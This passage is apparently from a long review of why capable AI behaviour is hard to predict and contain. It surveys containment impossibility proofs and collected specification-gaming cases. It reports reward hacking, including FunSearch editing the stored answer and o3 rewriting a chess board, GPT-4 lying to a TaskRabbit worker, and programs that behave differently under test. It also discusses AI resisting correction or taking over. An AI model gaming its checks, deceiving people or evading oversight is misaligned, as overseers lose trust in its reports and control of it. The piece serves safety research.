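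Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* doubted that there was anything special about predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. One pointed out that a pinball ends up in the hole at the bottom however it bounces, and that this takes no intelligence. Another replied that the pinball's fate follows from its chances of bouncing left or right at each bumper, whereas a list of chances for each of Kasparov's moves would not show that he is going to win. A reader also offered a more useful comparison, a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can predict when it will turn the heating on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room, but the room will stay at about 20°C. The thermostat responds to whatever has pushed the temperature away from the setting, so the result stays the same while the actions vary.

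### Rich domains

Tic-tac-toe is the standard contrast with chess. It has so few positions that a child can learn to force a draw, and then even the most intelligent opponent can do no better than draw. *Rich domain* gives two marks of a domain where no such guarantee is possible. The space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to search for all the best ones, and the known rules don't let people easily prove that some event will never happen.

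An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that this depends on where one draws the domain's boundary. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, who can't imagine everything it might play, but it is easy to contain in the wider world because the novice knows it won't knock the board over.

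The novice could not have that assurance about an agent with more ways to act. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess without playing better moves, including annoying the opponent, switching the pieces while nobody is looking, bribing the referee and drugging the other player. This is why *Rich domain* ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than chess or Go considered purely as games. Tic-tac-toe has simpler rules, but two people at a table can do many things that the rules don't mention. Similarly, a coding exercise may have one right answer, but the computer it runs on also has test files, logs and network connections.

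An agent does not have to be more intelligent than people to surprise them. Yudkowsky notes that it may search a part of the solution space that people find hard to think about, and he thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. The agent that steered the CoastRunners boat is an example. It was trained only on one video game, yet its designers did not foresee that it would circle a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race. An unexpected route is therefore weak evidence that a system is more intelligent than its designers, and such surprises can begin before systems overtake them.

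In *strong* uncontainability, people would not recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky's example is an eleventh-century household that wants to cool its rooms. The household would understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, which depends on facts about gases and heat that nobody in that century knew. If AI systems learn facts of this kind that people don't know, having a person read and approve their plans will offer less protection than it seems to.

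Some limits hold for any agent. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, collects predictions that earlier writers thought they could make even about vastly superior systems. For instance, no agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, and competing agents will probably behave in some ways that economists would recognise. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that greater intelligence doesn't help with some hard problems. A cleverer agent has no advantage if it can only guess a password, though it might think of asking someone who knows it.

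### When nobody is sure of the goal

To predict that a friend will get him to the airport on time, Yudkowsky says he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan well enough to get him there and knows the city. If any of these is in doubt, the prediction is too. For AI systems, the goal is usually the most doubtful of the three.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for the funder Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, describe a robot trained to find the red square in a maze. The robot has learned to prefer red ground, but its designers think it has learned to solve mazes. Once it is out in the world with access to red paint, it starts painting the ground. Both goals lead to the same behaviour in the maze, so even ten thousand successful runs there would not show the designers which goal the robot has.

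A simple calculation shows how this affects Vingean uncertainty. Let *q* be the probability that an agent has the intended goal, and *c* the probability that it achieves whatever goal it has. Suppose that achieving a different goal always rules out the intended result. The probability of the intended result is then at most *qc* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*). If *q* is 95 per cent, this limit is 59 per cent for a mediocre agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and 94 per cent for an excellent one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The limit rises with capability, but never above 95 per cent. If the agent has the wrong goal, greater capability lowers the maximum chance of the intended result, from 40 per cent with the mediocre agent to 1 per cent with the excellent one.

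A defect in training lowers *q*, often without anyone noticing. When an agent merely exploits a faulty score, someone who knows the scoring rule can at least predict that the score will be high. This was true of the boat, although that prediction would not have been enough to tell whether it would race. After a defect in training, the agent may not pursue even the written score. It may also have no single goal, just a habit that appears in some situations and not in others, and then nobody can predict its behaviour by working out what would serve a goal.

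Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that knowing a system's goal does not make its behaviour easier to predict. They consider three things "the goal" might mean. If it is a summary of how the system tends to behave, deriving the behaviour from it is circular. If it is something the system learned, nobody knows what it is. If it were something engineers had written directly into the system, it would allow prediction, but engineers do not build capable systems that way. The charge of circularity is too strong. People can reasonably infer Kasparov's goal from his past games and use it to predict new ones, as long as the new games resemble the old. The maze robot's past behaviour misled its designers because nothing in the maze distinguished between the two goals. Better tests could have done so, for example by putting a pot of red paint in the maze, but someone would have had to think of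 them.

An agent's abilities can be uneven too. A commenter on Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* complained that the page seemed to switch between two pictures. One focuses on extremely powerful agents, and in the other most of the main difficulties come from systems that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. People may be unable to predict such a system's moves because it is so clever, and also unable to predict its results because it is unreliable.

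### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Some authors have tried to turn these difficulties into proofs. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. He then supposes that a person could accurately predict its decisions. That person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. This is the chess argument again, and it too applies only to someone who predicts every decision, unaided and in time to use the prediction. Yampolskiy accepts that people may still make statistical predictions that are better than chance.

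People can sometimes rule out a bad result without predicting any particular action, so his further conclusion that AI can never be 100 per cent safe does not follow. For example, if a chess program chooses only from a list of legal moves, and the code that makes the list is correct, people can be certain that its next move will be legal without knowing which move it will be.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses Turing's theorem from the 1930s that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually halt or run for ever. If such a decider existed, somebody could write a program that runs the decider on its own code and then does the opposite of what the decider predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

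No program can decide correctly, for every program and input, whether running that program on that input will harm people. For any harmless program *T* and input *I*, we can write a new program that runs *T* on *I* and then harms people. The new program causes harm if and only if *T* halts on *I*, so a program that could always detect harm would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

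Nobody disputes the proof, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, points out that engineers need to judge only the programs they mean to run, not every possible program. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement either, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Researchers have also proved that a particular operating system correctly implements its specification. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are pessimists about AI, similarly note that people build reliable calculators even though, by the same reasoning, no procedure can tell for every program whether it behaves like a calculator.

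A safety checker can also reject every program it cannot prove safe. The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it allows this kind, which never approves a harmful program but rejects some harmless ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many useful systems the checker can approve.

Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver to show how hard particular cases can be. A busy beaver is the simple abstract machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among all machines with the same number of internal states. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. When the paper appeared, nobody knew whether the best five-state candidate, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, was the busy beaver, because about 40 other machines remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, resolved them all and confirmed the candidate with a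 computer-checked proof. The example now shows that even tiny programs can take decades to analyze, but also that people can settle a particular case without a general procedure.

Alfonseca and his co-authors anticipated the objection about particular programs. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, with the state of the world as its input, and they argue that known proof techniques work only for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. CSER replies that engineers could build a system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that people with pencil and paper can also run any program in principle, yet aren't unpredictable in principle. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that language models already have this ability. They think that, strictly speaking, only systems without it can be shown to be safe, so developers have to show that they can reliably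 build highly intelligent systems that lack it. The theorem doesn't require this. A chess program could run any program to choose its move, and every move it made would still be legal if it could pick only from a correct list of legal moves. Alfonseca told Pearson (2016), a journalist at Motherboard, that he didn't think anyone could feasibly make sure a superintelligence would never cause harm. His paper more cautiously suggests that in the best case people would have to accept an error rate that they can make as small as they like but not zero. The title of the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* goes well beyond that.

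The practical obstacles to proving a system harmless are different. A proof would first need a precise definition of harm, which the theorem assumes. It would also need a model of the world the system acts on and a way to reason about billions of weights. CSER accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and considers this a serious source of risk.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer their own argument, which is meant to cover particular systems as well. They start from the premise that no intelligent system can be certain how its deliberation will turn out before it deliberates. A safety test for the system would have to be simpler than the system, so the system could apply the test to itself and learn the outcome early. They conclude that no test can give certainty. The chess program is a counterexample, because it can establish before calculating that its move will be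 legal and still have to calculate which move to choose. A system can therefore be certain that the outcome will have some property while being uncertain what the outcome will be. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that probabilistic prediction is still possible, since people can be fairly sure in the morning that they won't have ice cream for dinner. They ask for such predictions to come with provable error margins, which nobody can yet supply for highly capable systems.

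### Blocked routes and second tries

Designers who can't predict which route an agent will take to its goal might forbid the bad ones. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why this tends to fail. Suppose the designers find an agent's highest-scoring option, *X*, harmful, and subtract a penalty from every option they recognise as the same kind. The other options keep their scores, so the agent now takes the highest-scoring of those. Options similar to *X* usually share the features that made it score well, so the new choice is often *X* with the smallest change that avoids the penalty.

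The entry's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it finds that it could give people heroin. When the programmers penalise that, it turns to cocaine. When they penalise every drug on the official schedules, it plans research into a new one. When they forbid it to administer any drug, it plans to pay people to administer drugs instead, and then to run advertisements for heroin. After each repair, its behaviour looks fine until it gains more options.

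The value of a list of forbidden routes therefore depends on how thoroughly the agent searches. Suppose 200 harmful routes score higher than the best honest one, and the designers have forbidden 190 of them. If the agent finds these routes at random, the list will block about 95 per cent of those it finds. But an agent that compares all its options will still take a harmful route, because the ten that remain all score higher than any honest one.

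Douglas Lenat's account of Eurisko, quoted in a discussion of *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, describes a similar historical case. Lenat used Eurisko, his program for discovering strategies, to design fleets for a naval wargame. Its work led to a fleet that swapped damaged warships with the supply ships in the rear. The rules explicitly allowed this, but players had done it only in desperation. The tournament's directors changed the rules for 1982, and by Lenat's account the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole involved a damaged ship sinking itself to avoid slowing the fleet.

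According to Arbital, designers should expect this pattern when an agent searches for whatever achieves some result, the domain is rich, and nobody can write down exactly what counts as a good outcome. In a simple domain such as tic-tac-toe, a designer can forbid the centre square and be sure that no other square has the same effect. The entry recommends listing what an agent may do instead of what it may not, which rules out some useful options for the same reason that a quantiliser does.

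Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed with the reasoning but drew a different lesson. He thought a system that maximises something subject to many exceptions was so plainly hopeless that sensible people wouldn't build one, and he was interested in designs that don't maximise an explicit goal at all. Yudkowsky thought their real disagreement was over whether advanced agents would end up searching for the maximum of something over a rich domain anyway. The whole argument depends on this question. Today's developers rarely write explicit penalties like those in the heroin story, but reinforcement learning does select for whatever scores highest, and repairs to an evaluator work much like penalties.

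So far the argument predicts a series of failures and repairs, as is usual in engineering. The heroin story ends in catastrophe because the AI becomes capable enough to stop the programmers from changing it, and then notices that it could alter people's brains directly. The earlier repairs worked because the programmers saw the plan in time and could still edit the system. *Advanced agent properties* warns that designers may need to have solved a problem by the time an AI first gains the relevant ability. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this point central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A failure with the first AI that can overpower humanity would leave engineers unable to try again.

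The conclusion needs several premises besides unpredictability. One of the remaining routes must be catastrophic and score higher than the harmless ones. The agent must also become able to resist correction while its goal is still wrong, and it must use that ability. The Arbital entry concedes that the story might end well if the AI kept checking new plans with its users, hid nothing from them and let them edit its goal, though it advises against relying on this. The argument also relies on the prediction that an agent with almost any goal will resist interference, because interference would stop it from reaching that goal. This is consistent with Vinge's principle because it predicts a result rather than particular moves. But it assumes that the agent pursues a stable goal over a long period, and a system with a jumble of habits might not.

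### Earning trust in stages

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that a powerful AI would take a command too literally and do terrible damage. They argue that organisations don't hand important decisions to untested systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would stop using it at once and its makers would redesign it. Any system given real power will already have passed many such tests.

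Much of this is true, and it describes how most harmful behaviour comes to light. Its weakness is that a good record in less important work is evidence about more important work only if the same goal explains the behaviour in both, and a system with more power has options it never had in the tests. A clean record is also limited evidence about rare failures. If a system gets through 1,000 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Getting that upper limit below one in a million would take about three million clean trials, all under conditions like those of the eventual use.

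A system might also behave well because it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor call this an engineering problem and say that developers already check for it. Developers can inspect a system's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on protections outside the AI, such as secure infrastructure and financial controls. Prospect discusses their paper alongside remarks by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI risk, who said that people were already catching AI systems in what looked like deliberate lies. This gives some support to both sides, because people noticed those lies before they did much harm, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but can't count the ones that went unnoticed.

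*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first but not stay gradual. Kapoor and Narayanan have since put more weight on preparing for failure. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, as only one of many defences, and want society's resilience to become central. Resilience is useful against unpredictable failures because nobody has to guess in advance how they will happen, but it doesn't address the claim that some failures allow no second try. The two camps disagree mainly about whether such failures are possible.

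### Limits that chaos sets

Superior intelligence might also achieve less than these arguments assume. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) base their case on chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a million times more accurately extends the forecast by only 20 days. Detailed weather forecasts become useless after about ten days, and no amount of intelligence could extend them indefinitely, because quantum physics makes some initial uncertainty unavoidable.

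AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so an AI can't do better, but it can at chess, where human play is far from perfect. In pinball nobody can plan beyond a few bounces, so an AI could beat a person only by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. Human brains may be partly like pinball, since chaos in networks of brain cells typically develops in under a second. If so, a plan that depends on a chosen remark setting off a long chain of human reactions is unrealistic, and people may be harder to manipulate than some accounts of superintelligence suggest.

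Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less in jobs with long time horizons, and that people with specialised AI tools could therefore compete with a superintelligence. They infer this from Swedish data indicating that doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts finds their conclusion unlikely, because chief executives may need other qualities, such as charisma, and intelligence still gives some advantage in a chaotic system even when the advantage is smaller.

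A stronger reply is that an agent that can observe and respond doesn't need a forecast that covers its whole plan. A thermostat holds a room at 20°C without predicting the weather, because it keeps correcting for whatever happens. AI Impacts itself notes that people could partly control the weather if they adjusted their efforts every day. Chaos is also largely irrelevant to unintended routes that run through software. If an agent edits a test file, the file stays edited, and the agent can know that the test will pass without predicting the weather or human brains. So chaos counts against the most elaborate stories of AI takeover, but it offers little protection against an agent that exploits a bug.

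### Understanding what people meant

The last objection is that a capable system should understand what its designers meant. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, then a red one after that is forbidden too. A better robot would treat the prohibitions as examples and infer that it shouldn't break any vases. One commenter thought the original problem unrealistic for any AI of roughly human ability, since a child who gets shouted at for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking blue ones is allowed.

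This objection has become stronger as language models have improved. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and they usually interpret a careless request as a sensible person would. Another commenter gave a technical argument for optimism, saying that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns and that "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. However, someone in the same discussion pointed out that the simplest pattern is not always the one people want. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" is a very simple pattern that fits everything the system has experienced.

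Understanding a wish is different from acting on it. People know that natural selection favoured whatever left the most descendants, yet very few men donate sperm as often as they can. The comparison is imperfect because developers can explain what they want and correct mistakes along the way, and evolution could do neither. When a model understands its designers' intentions, they at least have something to reinforce, which they did not have with the boat. Experiments are needed to show whether more capable models take fewer unintended routes, because theory gives reasons to expect either result. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the evaluator scores highly, and a model that knows exactly what its designers meant is also well placed to notice where the evaluator has got it wrong.

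## Collected cases from artificial evolution and game-playing agents

Some of the oldest evidence about unintended routes to goals comes from artificial evolution. A program creates a set of candidate designs, scores each one, copies the high scorers with random changes, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of generations. Designs survive on score alone, so nobody has to understand how they work. Game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning later supplied many similar cases.

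### Circuits that relied on their surroundings

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an attempt to evolve a circuit on a real chip. The circuit had to tell apart tones of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second by holding its output at five volts for one and zero for the other. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. Thompson used a ten-by-ten corner of it. He allowed no outside components and no clock, which would have made the task trivial by timing the input. Each cell passes on a signal in less than five nanoseconds, so one cycle of even the faster tone lasts at least 20,000 times longer than a cell's delay, and many people thought the task was impossible.

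A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit. In each generation, the computer loaded 50 strings onto the chip in turn, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones to each, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones. The system ran 5,000 generations in two to three weeks. That was about 250,000 tests, and there were some 10⁵⁴² possible strings. The search succeeded because small improvements could build on one another. Earlier experiments had failed with a cruder score based only on whether the output was above or below a threshold.

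By about generation 4,100 the circuit appeared to work perfectly, and Thompson tried to find out how. He first traced every wired path that could lead to the output, which eliminated about half the cells. Then a program picked cells at random and fixed their outputs at a constant value, leaving each one fixed if performance did not get worse. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of them had no wired path to the output. Fixing one cell whose output was not connected to anything severely worsened the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

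The chip's designers had meant its cells to switch cleanly between 0 and 1, but the evolved circuit used the transistors' behaviour between those states, which the designers' digital model leaves out. The circuit did the intended task, and Thompson had deliberately let evolution use the real physics of the silicon, so this was not reward hacking. It is an early example of a system that works by a mechanism its maker could not fully explain. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the circuit worked only at the temperatures of the laboratory and relied on the manufacturing quirks of that one chip. The score had never included performance on other chips or at other temperatures, so the process did not favour circuits that would work in those conditions.

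In *The Evolved Radio* (2002), Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, at 25,000 cycles per second. They withheld capacitors, the components that normally set an oscillator's frequency. The score rewarded any measurable signal, then closeness to the target frequency, then steadiness. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that evolution produced a circuit with a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks on its board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. The evaluator sampled the output for only two milliseconds (50 cycles of the intended wave), and the received signal looked steady enough over that time.

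### Exploited simulators and games

Evolution in software can test far more candidates than Thompson could at five seconds each, but errors in the simulator become part of the environment. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a program to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The plane's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and pressure on the drums slows the plane. The program had to vary the pressure so that the plane stopped quickly without too much stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot.

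Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. When the force on the hook was too large a number to store, the simulator's calculation could overflow and give zero. The simulator therefore recorded zero force for programs that braked with enormous force, and they earned perfect scores. Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but standard floating-point arithmetic turns an oversized number into infinity, not zero, so their short account probably leaves out a step.

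Q\*bert is an Atari game from the 1980s in which the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies. A team at the University of Freiburg used a simple evolutionary method to train an agent to score as highly as possible, and it exploited two bugs. In the first, which was already known, the agent lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it. It earned points for the kill without losing a life, and could repeat this. The second bug was new. If the agent finished the first level in a particular way, the game did not move on to the second level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the agent collected points while wandering about with no apparent purpose. This raised the record from about 24,000 to nearly a million, although the game's counter starts again after 99,999. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had never heard of the bug. Lehman and colleagues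 do not explain it.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that a researcher who uses Atari games only to test a learning algorithm has no reason to mind such a loophole, because the algorithm did find a way to score. But anyone who took the new record as a measure of skill at Q\*bert would be badly misled.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents kept finding new exploits after researchers fixed earlier ones. Two teams played in a simulated playground with movable blocks, ramps and walls. Reinforcement learning rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them. In an early version the playground had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and kept running away behind it. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it.

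The agents then developed strategies the researchers had hoped for. The hiders barricaded themselves in with blocks, and the seekers used ramps to climb over the walls. However, the simulator let an agent propel itself even when it was not touching the ground. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the playground to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would pass through the outer wall, so the seekers could not use it. These exploits were easier to spot than Feldt's overflow because boxes slid around with agents on top and ramps disappeared.

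### How the collections gathered their cases

Most such stories were never published. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually treated the incidents as annoyances, fixed the bug and published only the final experiment. To preserve the stories, Lehman's group asked for them on artificial evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 in what they call a "greatest hits" collection, with the submitters as co-authors. The collection includes successes as well as failures, sorted into badly specified scores, exploited bugs, legitimate solutions better than anyone expected, and similarities to living things.

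Victoria Krakovna merged several existing lists into *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018) and invited additions through an online form. The list covers all kinds of AI but includes only clear hacks, not solutions that are merely poor. By April 2020 it had about 60 entries.

*AI Finds A Way*, from August 2026, contains 26 cases. Sixteen are new, mostly told by the researchers involved, and ten come from interviews, blog posts and papers. Dharna and colleagues advertised for stories of AI surprising its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They also approached people who had told them such stories informally, for instance at a conference. They preferred surprises that turned up while researchers were studying something else, and mostly left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as simulated blackmail.

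The three collections overlap in contributors and cases. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped to organise the first and the last, and Krakovna is an author of the last. The boat race and the Q\*bert agent each appear in more than one collection, so adding up the entries would count some cases twice.

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. In the first, the score itself is flawed, as in the boat race. In the second, the score may be reasonable, but the environment lacks some constraint, and the agent gets round the task through a glitch or an omission. The usual remedy is to change what earns reward in the first case, and to fix the bug or add the missing rule in the second.

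Researchers found an example of each in the war game StarCraft II. They rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. Because of this flaw in the score, the agents let the shields recover and shot at the units again instead of finishing them off. In another experiment, the agents learned to run out of the area where they had control. The game's built-in AI then took over their army and fought well, and the agents collected the reward. The researchers fixed this by changing how the boundary worked.

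Dharna and colleagues admit that the distinction between flawed scores and flawed environments is fuzzy. They say they would have filed the runaway army under flawed scores if the researchers had penalised the behaviour instead, so the category depends partly on which repair was made. They class the evolved radio as a problem with the environment, but one could just as easily blame the score, which rewarded noise and was based on two milliseconds of output. The division is more useful for choosing a repair than for counting how often each cause occurs.

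### What cases can and cannot establish

A single well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that something cannot happen, and it can also reveal a mechanism. Thompson held cells at fixed values one at a time, which gave good evidence that unconnected cells mattered in his circuit, however unusual that circuit was. Testing more circuits would not make this finding more certain for the chip he tested.

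Collected cases cannot show how often surprises occur, because nobody knows how many experiments ran without one. Suppose researchers in a field have run a million experiments. If one in 10,000 produced a surprise and nine in ten of those surprises reached the organisers of a collection, the organisers would receive 90 stories. They would also receive about 90 if one experiment in ten produced a surprise and only one surprise in 1,100 reached them. The collection could therefore be identical whether surprises were rare or routine.

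Organisers choose striking cases, which makes surprises look more dramatic than they usually are, and researchers leave most surprises out of their papers, which makes them look rarer. Lehman and colleagues believe that surprise is routine in their field. They are in a good position to judge, but they are drawing on experience and suggest a survey to measure how common it is. They also warn of hindsight bias, since a reader who already knows the answer may wonder why nobody predicted it.

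Retelling introduces errors too. Thompson offered two possible explanations for his unconnected cells, but Lehman and colleagues state as fact that the circuit used electromagnetic coupling. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom face, so it turned the brick over. When DeepMind posted the article on a discussion site, a reader asked why the robot had not put the upturned brick on top of the blue one, which would have raised that face even higher. A co-author replied with a detail needed to make sense of the robot's behaviour: the reward was a fixed amount for getting the face above three centimetres, so extra height earned nothing.

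*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, is the most developed criticism of anecdotal evidence about AI. It criticises research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, by comparing it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence of language, but they did not count how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs.

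Their main example from AI is a safety test of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. The model got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that keeps bots off websites, by claiming to have poor eyesight. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the browser, but many people cited the case as a machine hiring and deceiving a human on its own initiative. Dharna and colleagues include the case and disclose the researcher's help, but add that the lie was the model's own choice. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders can't check how far the researcher led the model to lie.

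They think researchers should keep using anecdotes as illustrations, but should also report how often a behaviour occurred and under exactly what circumstances. One of their own examples is a study of language models playing chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8 per cent, a difference that a description of a single game would not reveal.

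This criticism applies only partly to the older cases. Summerfield and colleagues themselves cite specification gaming as a well-documented problem and a reason to take scheming seriously. Much of their criticism is about claims that a model *wanted* or *knew* something, and explaining why a program benefited from an overflow requires no such claim. Anyone with the same simulator can check whether the force comes out as zero. The criticism applies more strongly to the newer language-model cases. For example, *AI Finds A Way* has a section headed "Claude 3 Realizes It Is Being Tested", about a model that remarked that an out-of-place sentence on pizza toppings might be a joke or a test of its attention.

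Charles Ofria's experiment in the 2018 collection is a good reason to be cautious about such language. Ofria studied small self-copying programs that mutate, and wanted to stop them evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation he paused the system, measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level at first, then rose. He eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and sped up afterwards. When he made the inputs match those of the normal environment, programs evolved that performed the speed-raising tasks only at random, so one that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing. He solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent.

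People would readily call this deception in a language model, but these programs had no concept of a test or an experimenter. Selection deleted the ones that showed their speed in the test and kept the rest. So behaving well under test and differently afterwards does not prove that a system has a hidden intention. The tester still has a problem, because a system can defeat a test without one.

### Whether simulator bugs matter outside simulators

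Krakovna and colleagues argue that cases like Feldt's are relevant outside simulators because the root of the problem is the designers' false assumption, not the bug, and people make false assumptions about real software too. They are answering the common objection that such cases are amusing but irrelevant because the real world has no simulator bugs.

The objection is right about these particular tricks. A real aircraft won't stop gently because a number has rolled over to zero, and a real ramp won't slide through a solid wall. An agent that depends on such a trick will fail when it leaves the simulator. That failure is still a hazard if nobody notices the trick beforehand, for example if Feldt's program were connected to an aircraft's real brakes. Physical tests are slow, which limits how many candidates a search can compare.

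But the objection does not apply to every case. Thompson's circuit and the evolved radio involved no simulator. A more recent case took place in a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnets for nuclear fusion research. Researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used reinforcement learning to train a controller that held the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. It did so partly by using coils intended for a different purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to do it again in case something broke, so the team removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it successfully. The machine was not faulty. Every engineer there knew not to use the coils that way, so nobody had thought to give the controller that restriction.

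The objection hardly applies to an agent that works on a computer, because the software it can exploit is real. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, made real discoveries in mathematics by having a language model write programs, which an evaluator runs and scores. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch also found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed that answer to make it easier to match. Krakovna and colleagues had warned of this possibility in 2020. An agent confined to a simulator cannot reach the definition of its task, but outside a simulator the definition is stored on a computer or in somebody's head, where the agent may be able to change it.

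### Cases that compare weaker and stronger systems

Dharna and colleagues argue that modern language models make these failures worse because they give a search more knowledge. Their best evidence comes from NetHack, a dungeon game in which agents had to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. Earlier methods often failed. Researchers then trained an agent with an extra reward based on a language model's judgement of what looks like progress. It passed the program's check for success 40 per cent of the time, but it did so by staying on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Every monster's appearance then changed at random from moment to moment, and the program recorded a success when a monster next to the agent happened to look like the Oracle. No earlier algorithm had found this route. The researchers suspected that their agent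 found it because it explored more thoroughly and so met rarer parts of the game.

A Minecraft case in the same collection complicates the argument. Agents had to craft a series of tools, each of which helps to make the next. An agent could make an item appear without crafting it by choosing it from the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment. The item was useless, but the scoring program counted it. During reinforcement learning, a model trained on a broad range of human gameplay videos came to rely on this bug and never progressed to a pickaxe. A version trained only on the first few minutes of games, where people reliably make basic tools, did not come to rely on it. The researchers thought this was because it was better at crafting, since an agent that can go on to make valuable tools loses more than it gains by faking the first one.

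So extra ability may uncover an exploit in one task and make an exploit unattractive in another. Both explanations are the researchers' guesses, and the systems compared in each case differed in more than ability. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test systems of different strengths on the same flawed task and count how often each one takes the unintended route.

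## Experiments that vary capability and optimisation

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early experiment of this kind. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They also wrote a true reward for each proxy. They then trained agents of different strengths on the proxies alone, mostly by varying neural network size, and recorded both rewards. Depending on the task, the largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest.

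### An abrupt change on the highway

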